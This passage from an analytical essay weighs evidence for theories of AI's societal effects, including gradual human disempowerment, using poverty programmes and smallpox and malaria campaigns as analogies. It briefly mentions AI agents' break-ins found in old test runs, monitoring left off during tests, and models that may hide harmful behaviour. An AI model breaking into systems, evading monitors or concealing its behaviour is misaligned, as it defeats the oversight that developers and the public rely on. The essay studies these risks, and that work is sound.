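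But rising wages and strong growth, the two things most people would check first, would not count as evidence against this account. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. They also think the economy may boom while people lose influence. They may be right that wages and growth can mislead in this way.

### What Kulveit and colleagues want to measure

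Measurement is one of four kinds of response that Kulveit and colleagues propose. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic procedures still influence results.

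They also want early warnings of feedback between these areas, such as the use of AI in lobbying, and studies of similar changes in the past. They leave open three hard questions: how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, at what point people can no longer recover their influence, and whether any countermeasure is effective.

None of these proposals includes a value that would count against the theory, and some are doubtful proxies. For example, laws were growing more complex long before anyone used AI to draft them, and a parliament could use AI to simplify them.

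*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a large sample of real conversations between people and AI assistants. It found cases where assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word, and cases where users treated the assistant as an authority. In data from users who gave feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time. The cause is uncertain, but may partly be a change in who gave feedback. The study measured individuals' situations, such as whether their beliefs about reality are accurate, because these are easier to investigate than other forms of disempowerment. It therefore tests little of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a person can hold badly mistaken beliefs and still have a job, a vote and a government that needs her taxes.

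### Does the scenario leave out resistance?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks such scenarios are implausibly smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People notice what is happening to them, decide who is to blame and organise. Some will resist simply because they feel that someone is taking away their freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Others will defend the industry because they have grown attached to AI companions or depend on it for a living. Early choices, such as whether developers publish their models for anyone to run, may be hard to reverse. Different institutions may take the United States, the European Union and China down different paths. Jedlička even thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause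 an upheaval that redirects AI development before such systems arrive.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, elections, regulation and revolt. They argue that these depend on people's economic and military importance and will weaken as it declines. Jedlička's examples don't refute this. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s, but Jedlička himself says the direct impact was often short-lived. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike because studios still needed writers.

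He is more persuasive about the history that Kulveit and colleagues rely on. They use the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can turn money into political and cultural influence, which it did for decades. But governments eventually taxed cigarettes, banned much of the advertising and restricted smoking in public, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to 11.5% in 2021. Whether opposition could restrain AI in a similar way depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast people lose the means to make it effective, and neither paper estimates those speeds.

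Jedlička's account is no easier to prove wrong. He expects that AI's path may branch, reverse or change abruptly, that a revolt may succeed or may strengthen the existing order, and that events may follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them, so almost any history would fit. He acknowledges that he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. His critique is a good reason to be less confident in one smooth path to disempowerment, but it doesn't show how much less likely that outcome is.

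### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also study how AI interacts with companies and institutions, but reach much calmer conclusions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

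Their reason is that a lot has to happen before a better model changes society. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, lists four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the last step. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that harm arises mostly when people deploy AI, which gives employers, regulators and users many opportunities to prevent it.

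Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that use of AI lags behind access to it. Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites a survey in which the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year. These figures are from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how fast use has grown since.

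Slow adoption wouldn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because people could still lose their influence over several decades. They and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more about whether competition will weaken the things that slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice suits, professional codes and regulation to stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that keep people in charge to lose to those that don't. Researchers could test this by tracking whether companies that dropped human review of certain decisions gained more customers than similar companies that kept it.

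Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is also hard to test as a whole. They describe their thesis as "almost tautological" in many readers' minds. They argue that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. This is consistent, since the thesis concerns deployment, but it leaves fewer things that could change anyone's opinion. Asked what the world will be like in 2027, they say it will be much like 2025. They give no measure of similarity, so two people could disagree in 2027 about whether the forecast came true. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless or until there is a discontinuity. He needs to specify in advance what would count as one, because otherwise the framework's defenders could explain any failure by saying that the discontinuity had arrived.

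Narayanan and Kapoor make two narrower predictions that are better: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes both. Election forecasts are easy to score because they can be compared with the results. Persuasion is harder to score because someone has to decide what a person's interests are. If an AI system collected more for charity than trained fundraisers did, that might not contradict the prediction, because the donors might still be glad they gave.

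### A systemic theory of poverty

Neither of these theories has led to a programme that anyone could compare with doing nothing, but a systemic theory of poverty has. The economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that poor African villages stay poor because hunger, disease, bad schools and lack of money each make the others worse, so fixing them one at a time achieves little. In 2005, the Millennium Villages Project, which he led, began tackling them together. It provided fertiliser, mosquito nets, clinics, schools and clean water at sites in ten African countries.

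In 2010 the project reported large improvements since it began. The economists Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes replied in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* (2011) that many of the same things had improved in the surrounding regions. Mobile phone ownership, for example, had soared both at the Kenyan site and in the rest of rural Kenya. The project had chosen comparison villages only after it was under way, so nobody could be sure how similar they had been to the project's own villages at the start. Clemens and Demombynes recommended choosing pairs of similar places for any new sites and randomly picking one of each pair to receive the programme.

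The dispute got worse in 2012, when the project's researchers reported in *The Lancet* that deaths of young children were falling three times as fast in the villages as in the countries around them. Clemens, Demombynes and two colleagues pointed out that the two rates came from different periods. Child deaths had been falling faster across Africa in recent years, so the older national figures made the villages look better. The project's researchers withdrew the claim.

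Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues published the final evaluation, *The Millennium Villages Project*, in 2018. They chose comparison villages that had resembled the project's villages as closely as possible, then surveyed both in 2015. Averaged over the ten sites, 30 of 40 outcomes were significantly better in the project villages. The largest differences were in farming and health, but poverty, measured by household consumption, did not differ significantly. The project met a third of its targets. Total spending at the sites, including money from governments and other donors, was $132 per person a year in the first half of the project and $109 in the second.

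These results are much better than critics might have expected, and a broad programme clearly can have measurable effects. But Mitchell and colleagues had no survey of the comparison villages from 2005, so they can't rule out that some of the differences already existed then. The results also support the theory of a poverty trap less well than they support the project. Bed nets and fertiliser would improve health and harvests whether or not poverty is a trap, but if the project had broken a trap, consumption should have risen as well. And because every site received the whole package, nobody can tell whether the parts achieved more together than they would have separately. Testing that would have required some villages with only the health work, some with only the farming work, some with both and some with neither.

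Early planning allowed evaluators to compare changes over time at a later site in northern Ghana, which nobody could do properly for the original villages. The British government paid for an evaluation that surveyed project and comparison villages when the work started in 2012. Masset and colleagues reported in *Aiming High and Falling Low* (2020) that some indicators had improved, but not monetary poverty, child mortality or undernutrition. The project site was a single area, so a local drought or a change in government could still distort the comparison.

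Whoever runs a broad programme should therefore choose and survey the comparison sites before spending any money on the programme. A government that wants to try a set of AI rules could introduce them in some regions or industries two years before the others. This won't work for harms that cross borders, because there is no unaffected place to use as a comparison, but many of the steps that lead to those harms happen in particular companies and countries, which can be compared.

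### Ways to test a systemic claim

The easiest way to hold a systemic claim to a standard of evidence is to write down in advance which results would make one give it up. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on what AI agents need in order to work reliably, does this for each of its main claims. One is that agents improve sharply once their working environment passes a certain threshold. The paper states that if the data show smooth improvement instead, the claim will be retracted and the point conceded to Narayanan and Kapoor.

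Dated forecasts keep people from reinterpreting their claims later, and may also show which of a person's claims deserve trust. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his technical predictions eerily accurate, but say that his social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that he conceded this. One forecaster's record proves little, but it is a reason for caution about every account of AI's social effects, including Narayanan and Kapoor's.

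A leading indicator should change before the harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning a leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system that would show when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think this capability is necessary but not always sufficient for a large effect. A warning would therefore signal when to start watching for that effect, and the absence of one would be mildly reassuring.

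Process tracing means checking a single case for the steps that a theory predicts. For example, OpenAI hasn't explained why its monitoring system was off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that staff skipped monitoring because of competition, and then gets access to their messages. The table uses invented probabilities for two things she might find in them.

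| Evidence | Chance of finding it if competition was the cause | Chance of finding it if not | Her estimate if she finds it | Her estimate if she doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff mention a deadline | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| A manager tells staff to skip the monitor in order to beat a rival | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Finding messages about deadlines would barely support the theory, since staff at most companies mention deadlines, but finding none would be strong evidence against it. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a theory has to get through it to survive. The manager's order would be a smoking gun, meaning that finding it would nearly settle the matter. Not finding it would mean little, since people seldom write such things down, so an analyst who looks only for smoking guns may never find out that her theory is wrong.

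In a natural experiment, a change outside the researcher's control affects some people and not others, for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. Luis Martínez used two such changes in Colombia to test a claim close to the one about rentier states. Updated property valuations raised some towns' tax revenue, and changes in the world oil price raised others' royalties. In *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance*, he found that extra tax revenue improved local public services more than the same amount in royalties did. This fits the idea that governments serve people better when they depend on those people for money. However, Haber and Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them less democratic. The analogy central to the argument about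 states is therefore plausible but contested.

Jedlička emphasises differences between countries, and these could provide similar tests for AI. If one country restricts automated decisions in public services and a similar neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare how officials treat citizens in each.

### Three indicators for one claim

*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that as AI takes over paid work, governments will depend less on their citizens and so respond less to what citizens want. Each of the three links in this claim needs its own test. The values below are illustrative, and researchers on both sides should agree on the real ones before they see the data.

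| Link | Indicator | Value in 2032 that would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reduces people's share of income | Labour's share of GDP | Since 2026, it has fallen by less than 1 percentage point more in the ten countries that use AI most at work than in ten otherwise similar countries that use it least |
| Governments then depend less on workers | Share of government revenue from taxes on wages | It has fallen by less than 1 point in countries where labour's share of GDP has fallen by 5 or more |
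| Governments then respond less to citizens | Share of policy changes with majority support that governments adopt within two years | It has fallen by less than 2 points, on average, in ten countries where wage taxes' share of revenue has fallen by 5 or more |

Labour's share of income is a better test than wages because Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall towards zero even if people remain prosperous. The comparison between countries matters because the share also moves for other reasons. In the United States it fell by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before companies could replace many workers with AI.

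The third indicator needs a lot of data. If each country has 200 such proposals before the change and 200 after it, and governments adopt about 30% of them, the average change across ten countries has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. If the observed fall were under 2 points, a true fall of more than 5 would then be unlikely. Collecting this much data is feasible, since Gilens and Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with public opinion in a 2014 study. They found that average citizens had little independent influence on policy, though other researchers dispute this. If Gilens and Page are right, the American government paid little attention to ordinary workers even when it depended on them, and dependence may protect people less than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

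If AI use at work is still low in 2032, or no country's revenue has shifted enough, the claim will remain untested, and neither side should count that as a success. The indicators also can't show that a loss of influence is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Proof of that would come too late to act on, so a fall in all three indicators would have to be reason enough to intervene.

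## Testing the criteria on disease campaigns

Nobody will know for years which account of AI's effects on society is right, but public health experts have argued over narrow campaigns and broad reform for about a century, and many of the results are known. Early in the twentieth century, some malaria experts wanted large campaigns to kill mosquitoes or hand out drugs, while others wanted to build up clinics and sanitation slowly, district by district. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes spectacular successes for the first group, such as stopping malaria during the construction of the Panama Canal. But in 1939 one expert summed up the prevailing view as "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy". Lasting control seemed to need the health services that the second group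 was building.

The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence against his view, and the attempt to eradicate malaria is the best evidence for it. It is harder to tell which side a third case, the dispute over primary health care, supports. Each case can be judged by whether the campaign attacked the main cause of the harm, whether its measure tracked that harm, how soon results came in, and whether the wider system undid the gains.

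### Smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox, the disease was still spreading in about 30 countries. WHO later estimated that 10 to 15 million people caught it that year and about 2 million died. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. According to WHO's official history, the campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international donors. Smallpox had been costing the world more than $1 billion a year in illness, deaths and routine vaccination.

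A single virus caused every case of smallpox, and it lived only in people. In the earlier arithmetic, f was 1, because the virus had no other route once vaccination blocked its spread between people. A campaign against yellow fever had failed decades earlier because forest monkeys also carry that virus, and mosquitoes can always bring it back to people.

Smallpox was also easy to find because it caused a distinctive rash on the face and limbs. Health workers could show villagers a picture and ask whether they had seen anyone with a similar rash. Healthy people did not carry the disease. The freeze-dried vaccine kept for about a month in tropical heat, and one dose protected for years. Vaccination also left a scar, so an inspector could see who had received it.

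WHO originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of people in every country affected by smallpox. In December 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine to do this in eastern Nigeria. He asked missionaries to report cases by radio, and his team vaccinated the people around each case. Smallpox disappeared from the region within about six months, although vaccinators had reached fewer than half of its people.

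Suppose a region has 10 million people and 200 active outbreaks. Vaccinating 80% of the people takes 8 million doses, while vaccinating 1,000 people around each outbreak takes 200,000. The second method, called surveillance and containment, works only if teams find outbreaks quickly. Smallpox teams also learned quickly whether they had succeeded, because each round of infection took about two weeks. If new cases appeared outside the vaccinated ring after that, the team had missed someone.

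The new method also replaced a poor proxy, the number of vaccinations given. Under mass vaccination, vaccinators could raise that number by returning to the same schoolchildren while missing the poor and migrant families among whom smallpox spread. Counting outbreaks was much closer to measuring the harm, but local officials often hid outbreaks to avoid blame, and in 1967 countries reported only about one case in a hundred. Campaign staff therefore searched for cases themselves, and later paid rewards to people who reported one. The rewards were hard to abuse because staff checked each report and nobody could easily fake the rash.

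When health workers in northern India began searching for smallpox village by village in late 1973, they found thousands of unreported cases. India's reported total rose from about 88,000 in 1973 to about 188,000 in 1974, partly because of the searches and partly because of a large epidemic. The health minister of Bihar, the worst-affected state, wanted to return to mass vaccination but agreed to wait. India had its last natural case in May 1975.

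The smallpox campaign had a narrow aim, but it relied on existing health services. For the searches in India, it borrowed thousands of their staff for about a week each month. After it succeeded, governments stopped vaccinating, which saved money but left younger people more vulnerable to mpox, a related virus, and to any smallpox that escaped from a laboratory. An escape in Birmingham, England, killed a woman in 1978, and the Soviet Union secretly developed smallpox as a weapon. So far, these harms have been tiny compared with the 2 million deaths a year that smallpox once caused.

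### Malaria

In 1955, WHO's member states approved a programme to eradicate malaria with DDT, an insecticide that workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses once or twice a year. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on a wall after biting someone, and the DDT killed them there.

The malaria parasite needs ten days or more inside a mosquito before the mosquito can infect anyone. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live for ten days (0.9¹⁰). If spraying lowers daily survival to 70%, only about 3% do (0.7¹⁰). Halving the number of mosquitoes only halves transmission. Macdonald showed this with a mathematical model in the 1950s, which strengthened the case for eradication. After a few years with almost no transmission, few people would still carry the parasite, and the spraying could stop.

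*Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* reports that malaria cases in Brazil fell from 6 million to 37,000. *Global Fight against Malaria* reports that cases in India fell from 75 million to a few thousand, although official Indian counts never went much below 50,000 a year. *The Global Health System* credits the programme with considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich countries. The programme left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start.

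Malaria lacked most of the features that had made smallpox an easy target.

| Condition | Smallpox | Malaria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising a case | Neighbours can see the rash | The fever resembles many others, so someone has to test the blood |
| Hidden infection | Healthy people don't spread it | Many people carry the parasite without symptoms, and one kind can cause relapses months later |
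| Protection after infection | Usually lifelong | Partial, and it fades when people are no longer exposed |
| Main tool | One dose of vaccine protects for years | DDT lasts six months or more on a wall, and mosquitoes can become resistant |

*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which looks for lessons from smallpox, still describes the tools for eliminating malaria as "imperfect, impermanent". Staff need to notice when such tools stop working, and the programme's designers made that harder. According to Nájera and colleagues, the designers assumed they already had all the knowledge they needed, so they considered research superfluous and local changes to the plan a breach of discipline. Countries could get international money only by adopting the standard method, and they gave up draining marshes and preventing bites. At first the designers thought even antimalarial drugs were redundant.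 WHO trained new managers, preferably young ones, because experienced malaria experts kept adapting the plan to local conditions.

Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had already appeared in Greece in 1951. Supporters of eradication took this as a reason to hurry, before the insecticide stopped working elsewhere. That made sense if the programme could finish in time, but critics pointed out in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* argues that this urgency made the programme too simple and uniform.

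Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was a model for training malaria experts. After its official count of cases fell to 17 in 1963, it stopped most of its spraying.

| Year | Reported malaria cases in Sri Lanka |
| --- | --- |
| 1946 | About 2.8 million |
| 1963 | 17 |
| 1964 | 150 |
| 1965 | 308 |
| 1966 | 499 |
| 1967 | 3,466 |
| 1968 | About 440,000 |
| 1969 | About 538,000 |

Malaria cases in Sri Lanka rose almost thirtyfold in the three years after 1963, but the surveillance system did not respond. It also made no allowance for the periodic return of malaria epidemics there, which Sri Lankan doctors had known about for 30 years. Information arrived every year, so slow feedback wasn't the main problem.

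One reason may be how managers used their measures. WHO's expert committee had advised them to search more intensively as cases fell to "manageable proportions". Managers found this too vague, so the committee gave them figures for deciding when to stop spraying, eventually including fewer than 0.1 infections per 1,000 people a year. The committee insisted that local experience should also guide them, but managers quickly adopted the figures as thresholds. Sri Lanka had about 11 million people, so its 499 cases in 1966 came to about 0.04 per 1,000, less than half the limit. A manager who checked only the level would have felt safe, despite the alarming trend.

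By the time Sri Lanka resumed large-scale spraying, its main malaria mosquito was becoming resistant to DDT, and in the 1970s the country switched to a more expensive insecticide. The United States, which had provided over 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, had stopped contributing in 1963. Research had also shrunk because malaria seemed to be disappearing, and few young scientists trained to study it. In 1969, WHO's member states accepted that eradication was not yet feasible in some countries and that controlling malaria there was a valid step. Budgets shrank further in the 1970s, and severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey. To protect what they had achieved, managers kept spraying the best-protected areas, which left less for the places with the most malaria.

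The programme failed to eradicate malaria, but it spared millions of people the disease for years, and *A sticky situation* describes elimination as unexpectedly stable in the countries that achieved it. WHO certified Sri Lanka malaria-free in 2016, after health workers had combined several insecticides with bed nets, prompt treatment and mobile clinics that looked for infected people. So Sri Lanka's target in the 1960s was reasonable, but the country relied too much on one method and stopped checking carefully once the numbers looked good.

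### Health for all, or a few cheap measures

By the 1970s, many health officials had turned against campaigns aimed at single diseases. In September 1978, delegates from 134 governments met in Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and declared that everyone should have an acceptable level of health by 2000. They planned to achieve this through primary health care, which included vaccines, essential drugs and treatment for common illnesses, as well as food, safe water, sanitation and education. Communities would help to plan and run it. *Alma-Ata 30 years on* (Lawn, Rohde and colleagues, 2008) reports that, at the time of the meeting, only China had shown that such an approach could work across a whole country.

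In *Selective Primary Health Care* (1980, first published in 1979), Walsh and Warren called this goal "above reproach" but unattainable because of its cost and the number of trained people it required. They proposed ranking diseases by how common, deadly and disabling they were, and by how feasible they were to control. Lassa fever killed 30% to 66% of patients in known outbreaks, but nobody could control it. Roundworm infected a billion people but rarely killed them. Malaria ranked highest of the three because it killed about a million children a year in Africa alone, and spraying and drugs worked against it.

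Their package consisted of a few vaccines, encouragement to breastfeed, a malaria drug for children with fever, and oral rehydration, in which a child with diarrhoea drinks a solution of salts and sugar to replace lost fluid. A mobile team could deliver the package by visiting every four to six months.

| Approach | Yearly cost per person | Cost per infant or child death prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
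| Selective package | $0.25 | $200–250 |
| Spraying against malaria | $2.00 | $600 |
| Basic primary health care (median) | $2.00 | $700 |

The selective package was cheapest, but its figures were projections because nobody had tried such a programme. The figures for basic care came from real projects, many of which had no control group, and the cost of preventing a death ranged from $144 to $20,000. Walsh and Warren also acknowledged that they had counted only deaths, leaving out illness, disability and benefits such as the time women save when water is nearby.

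Even if the table is taken at face value, the better approach can depend on who is funding it. In an area of 500,000 people, the selective package would cost $125,000 a year and prevent about 560 deaths. Basic care would cost $1 million and prevent about 1,430, so preventing the extra 870 or so would cost about $1,000 per death. (The medians come from different projects, so these estimates are rough.) A donor with $1 million could save more lives by running the selective package in eight such areas, but a government responsible for one area might reasonably pay for basic care.

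James Grant, who became head of the United Nations children's agency, UNICEF, in 1980, promoted a package called GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. The historian Cueto (2004) explains that these measures had clear targets and seemed easy to monitor, so they could show results quickly and attract money. GOBI left out treatment for pneumonia and other acute respiratory infections, a major cause of infant deaths. Treatment required antibiotics, which health workers without medical degrees often weren't allowed to give. A malaria drug was also dropped from the package. So the choice of measures depended partly on what was easy to deliver and count, as well as on what was killing children.

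### What GOBI achieved

Immunisation was the biggest success. Lawn and colleagues report that the share of the world's children who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 20% to 75% in ten years. In Colombia, where priests, teachers and police officers helped with the campaign, infant coverage rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990.

Vaccination coverage is a proxy for children's health, and a fairly good one for the diseases the vaccines prevent. *Health for all beyond 2000* (Hall and Taylor, 2003) reports that recorded measles cases fell from over 4 million in 1980 to under 0.8 million about two decades later. But a child who avoids measles may die of something else. *Why Health Improves* (Rifkin and Walt, 1986) cites a project in Kasongo, Zaire, where vaccination clearly reduced measles deaths but about as many children died overall.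 Later studies in Bangladesh and elsewhere found that vaccinated children had lower overall death rates, so it seems that Kasongo was an exception or its results were misread.

According to United Nations estimates, the share of children who died before the age of five fell by roughly a fifth in each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s, with no sudden improvement. Debt and recession might have slowed or stopped the decline in the 1980s without the vaccines, or the early estimates may be wrong. Either way, the jump in vaccine coverage is much better established than the number of lives it saved.

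The measures that relied on parents were less dependable. Some oral rehydration programmes reportedly reduced children's deaths from diarrhoea by more than 40%, but *Primary Health Care, Selective or Comprehensive, Which Way to Go?* (Obimbo, 2003) notes that parents sometimes mixed the solution wrongly and made children worse. Counting the packets distributed could also mislead. In one Bangladeshi project, 40% of packets went to people over 14 and only 3% to babies under one. Health workers monitoring growth weighed children and filled in charts, but often could not help a child who wasn't growing because the family had too little food.

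Some of the gains didn't last. By 1999, worldwide coverage with the three doses had fallen to 71%. Lawn and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of Grant's leadership and to managers using data less. In Kenya, immunisation coverage fell from 60% to 32% between 1987 and 1997, when donors withdrew their support. As with malaria, success had depended on outside money, but a government could rebuild immunisation coverage without having to overcome resistant mosquitoes.

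### Why the broader plan was hard to carry out

Kenneth Newell, one of the architects of primary health care, called the selective version a "counter-revolution". He and other critics thought it drew money away from the services poor people needed and left control with foreign experts. Obimbo also objects that each programme set up its own training, supplies and reporting, and that health workers who had learned to treat one disease at a time made mistakes with children who had several.

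Warren himself later put more weight on social policy. In 1985 he ran a conference on China, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala, which had achieved good health at low cost. He attributed their success to adequate food, widespread education and fairly distributed health services. But the organisers chose these places because they had done well, so the conference couldn't show how often similar policies had failed elsewhere.

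Most governments that endorsed the Alma-Ata declaration never carried it out. Nobody had worked out who would pay. Many doctors didn't want to move to villages or work alongside people with a few months' training. Officials in charge of farming or schools had their own priorities. *The WHO and Primary Health Care during the 1980s* (2015) adds that planners assumed each village was united and would follow its leaders, but villages were divided. Some governments used the declaration mainly for show. Argentina's military regime, for example, endorsed it but made no tangible reforms.

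Supporters also did little to find out whether it worked. They tended to count outputs, such as the number of health workers trained, and Lawn and colleagues found almost no evaluations comparing the two approaches. Hall and Taylor offer a rare comparison from 40 villages in the Gambia. Some villages received a village health worker, a trained birth attendant and a nurse shared with other villages, but all had access to vaccination and services for mothers and children.

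| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 1982–1983 | 1992–1994 | 1994–1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Villages with primary health care | 134 | 69 | 89 |
| Villages without it | 155 | 91 | 78 |

Hall and Taylor take this as evidence that primary health care reduces infant deaths when it has enough resources. But by 1992–1994, deaths had fallen by 65 per 1,000 in the villages with primary health care and by 64 in those without it. Vaccination and the other services that both groups shared could explain why both improved, so the comparison supports those services more than it supports what primary health care added. Supervision weakened after 1994, and deaths then rose in the villages with the extra workers and fell in the others. This may mean that supervision mattered, but figures from 40 villages can also vary by chance.

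Later programmes tried to combine the approaches. Grant had always intended to add services once the first few succeeded. Lawn and colleagues say that Thailand, Malaysia and Mexico progressed from GOBI to comprehensive health systems, while the range of services remained limited in Bangladesh and even immunisation coverage stayed low in Nigeria. Many countries have also handed out vitamin A and deworming tablets on polio vaccination days. Some experts call this kind of compromise "diagonal", because people often call single-disease programmes vertical and general services horizontal.

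WHO and UNICEF also developed a method for training health workers to assess a sick child for several illnesses at once, including pneumonia. In Tanzania, researchers found that child deaths over two years were 13% lower in districts that used the method than in similar districts that didn't, at no higher cost. The study covered only four districts, so they couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference in deaths. Staff in ordinary clinics could follow the method's fairly simple rules, and researchers could measure the effects.

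### How much three cases can prove

Smallpox's suitability for eradication is easy to explain in hindsight. At the time, WHO's member states approved the intensified campaign's budget by only a couple of votes, and WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail. The malaria programme had passed by an overwhelming majority. Someone applying the four questions in advance might have predicted the outcomes better, since the resistant mosquitoes in Greece and the lack of any plan for tropical Africa were already known in 1955. But this is weak support for the questions, because it is always possible to find some that fit once the results are known.

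Polio is a useful check because the questions were not drawn from it. Like smallpox, it has an effective vaccine and no animal host, but most infected people have no symptoms, so the virus can spread unnoticed. The campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (González-Silva and Rabinovich, 2021) reports that the wild virus remained in only two countries in 2019, but that weakened virus from the vaccine had regained its strength in places and was causing new outbreaks. Someone applying the smallpox conditions to polio would have predicted a harder campaign, but probably not outbreaks caused by the vaccine virus.

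Each campaign's outcome also has many possible causes. *A sticky situation* attributes malaria's retreat to the eradication programme or to another change at the time, such as economic growth. Nájera and colleagues note that most of the retreat was in areas that already had working control programmes. Countries that can run a good campaign also tend to have better roads, clinics and schools, so their success can't show what the campaign would have achieved without those advantages. Choosing comparison areas in advance would have helped, as it would have in the Millennium Villages.

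The method that worked against smallpox could also work against AI harms, at least those that leave a trace. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by going back through old test runs, much as health workers in India searched for unreported cases. A developer could also repeat Sri Lanka's mistake if it cut back its monitoring after a few quiet years because incidents were below some limit. But most of the conditions that allowed the smallpox campaign to end are missing for AI. Developers keep building new models, attackers change their methods, and a model may hide its harmful behavior, whereas smallpox caused a visible rash. Smallpox teams could also learn from thousands of outbreaks, while people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may have no earlier one to study. A funder should therefore expect most AI safeguards, like malaria control, to need maintenance and replacement for as long as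 people use the technology, and should budget for that from the start.

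## Deciding before the evidence is complete

Regulators often have to decide on a rule before anyone knows whether the danger is real. If they wait too long, people may get hurt, and if they act on every plausible warning, they will impose expensive rules against dangers that don't exist. How much evidence they should demand depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion and, if the danger is real, would prevent $50 billion of damage. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected benefit is p × $50 billion, which exceeds the cost when p is above 2/50, or 4%. More generally, a regulator should act when

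p > C / L

where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avert. If the same rule cost $30 billion, p would have to exceed 60%.

L is only the loss that the rule would avert, so an advocate can't justify a vague rule just by describing a terrible outcome. Opponents of a rule can inflate C. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

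### The case for evidence-based AI policy

In 2025, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued for evidence-based AI policy. They want rules to rest on evidence that is credible and useful for choosing an action. What counts as credible varies by field. Health officials usually want trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept forecasts based on theory. For AI, Bommasani's group would focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology such as a search engine.

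By their account, AI was already causing harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. The evidence was only partial for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have since strengthened the evidence on hacking.

Bommasani's group wants regulators to act before the evidence is complete. It proposes incentives for testing models before release, and outside testers would disclose who paid them and how much access they had. Large developers would have to tell the public more about their safety practices, and governments would monitor harms after release. Researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith would get legal protection, because developers' terms of service often forbid such work. Governments would also strengthen defences useful with or without AI, such as software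 security and checks on companies that sell biological materials.

Another proposal is to agree in advance which evidence would trigger which response. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls this an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But the trigger is usually a test result, so it is only as reliable as the test. Somebody also has to enforce the commitment. Transformer predicts that companies under competitive pressure will ignore voluntary promises, and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause supports that prediction. Transformer also warns that a government that starts legislating only after a model has the dangerous capability might need another two years.

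### Why the evidence may be lopsided

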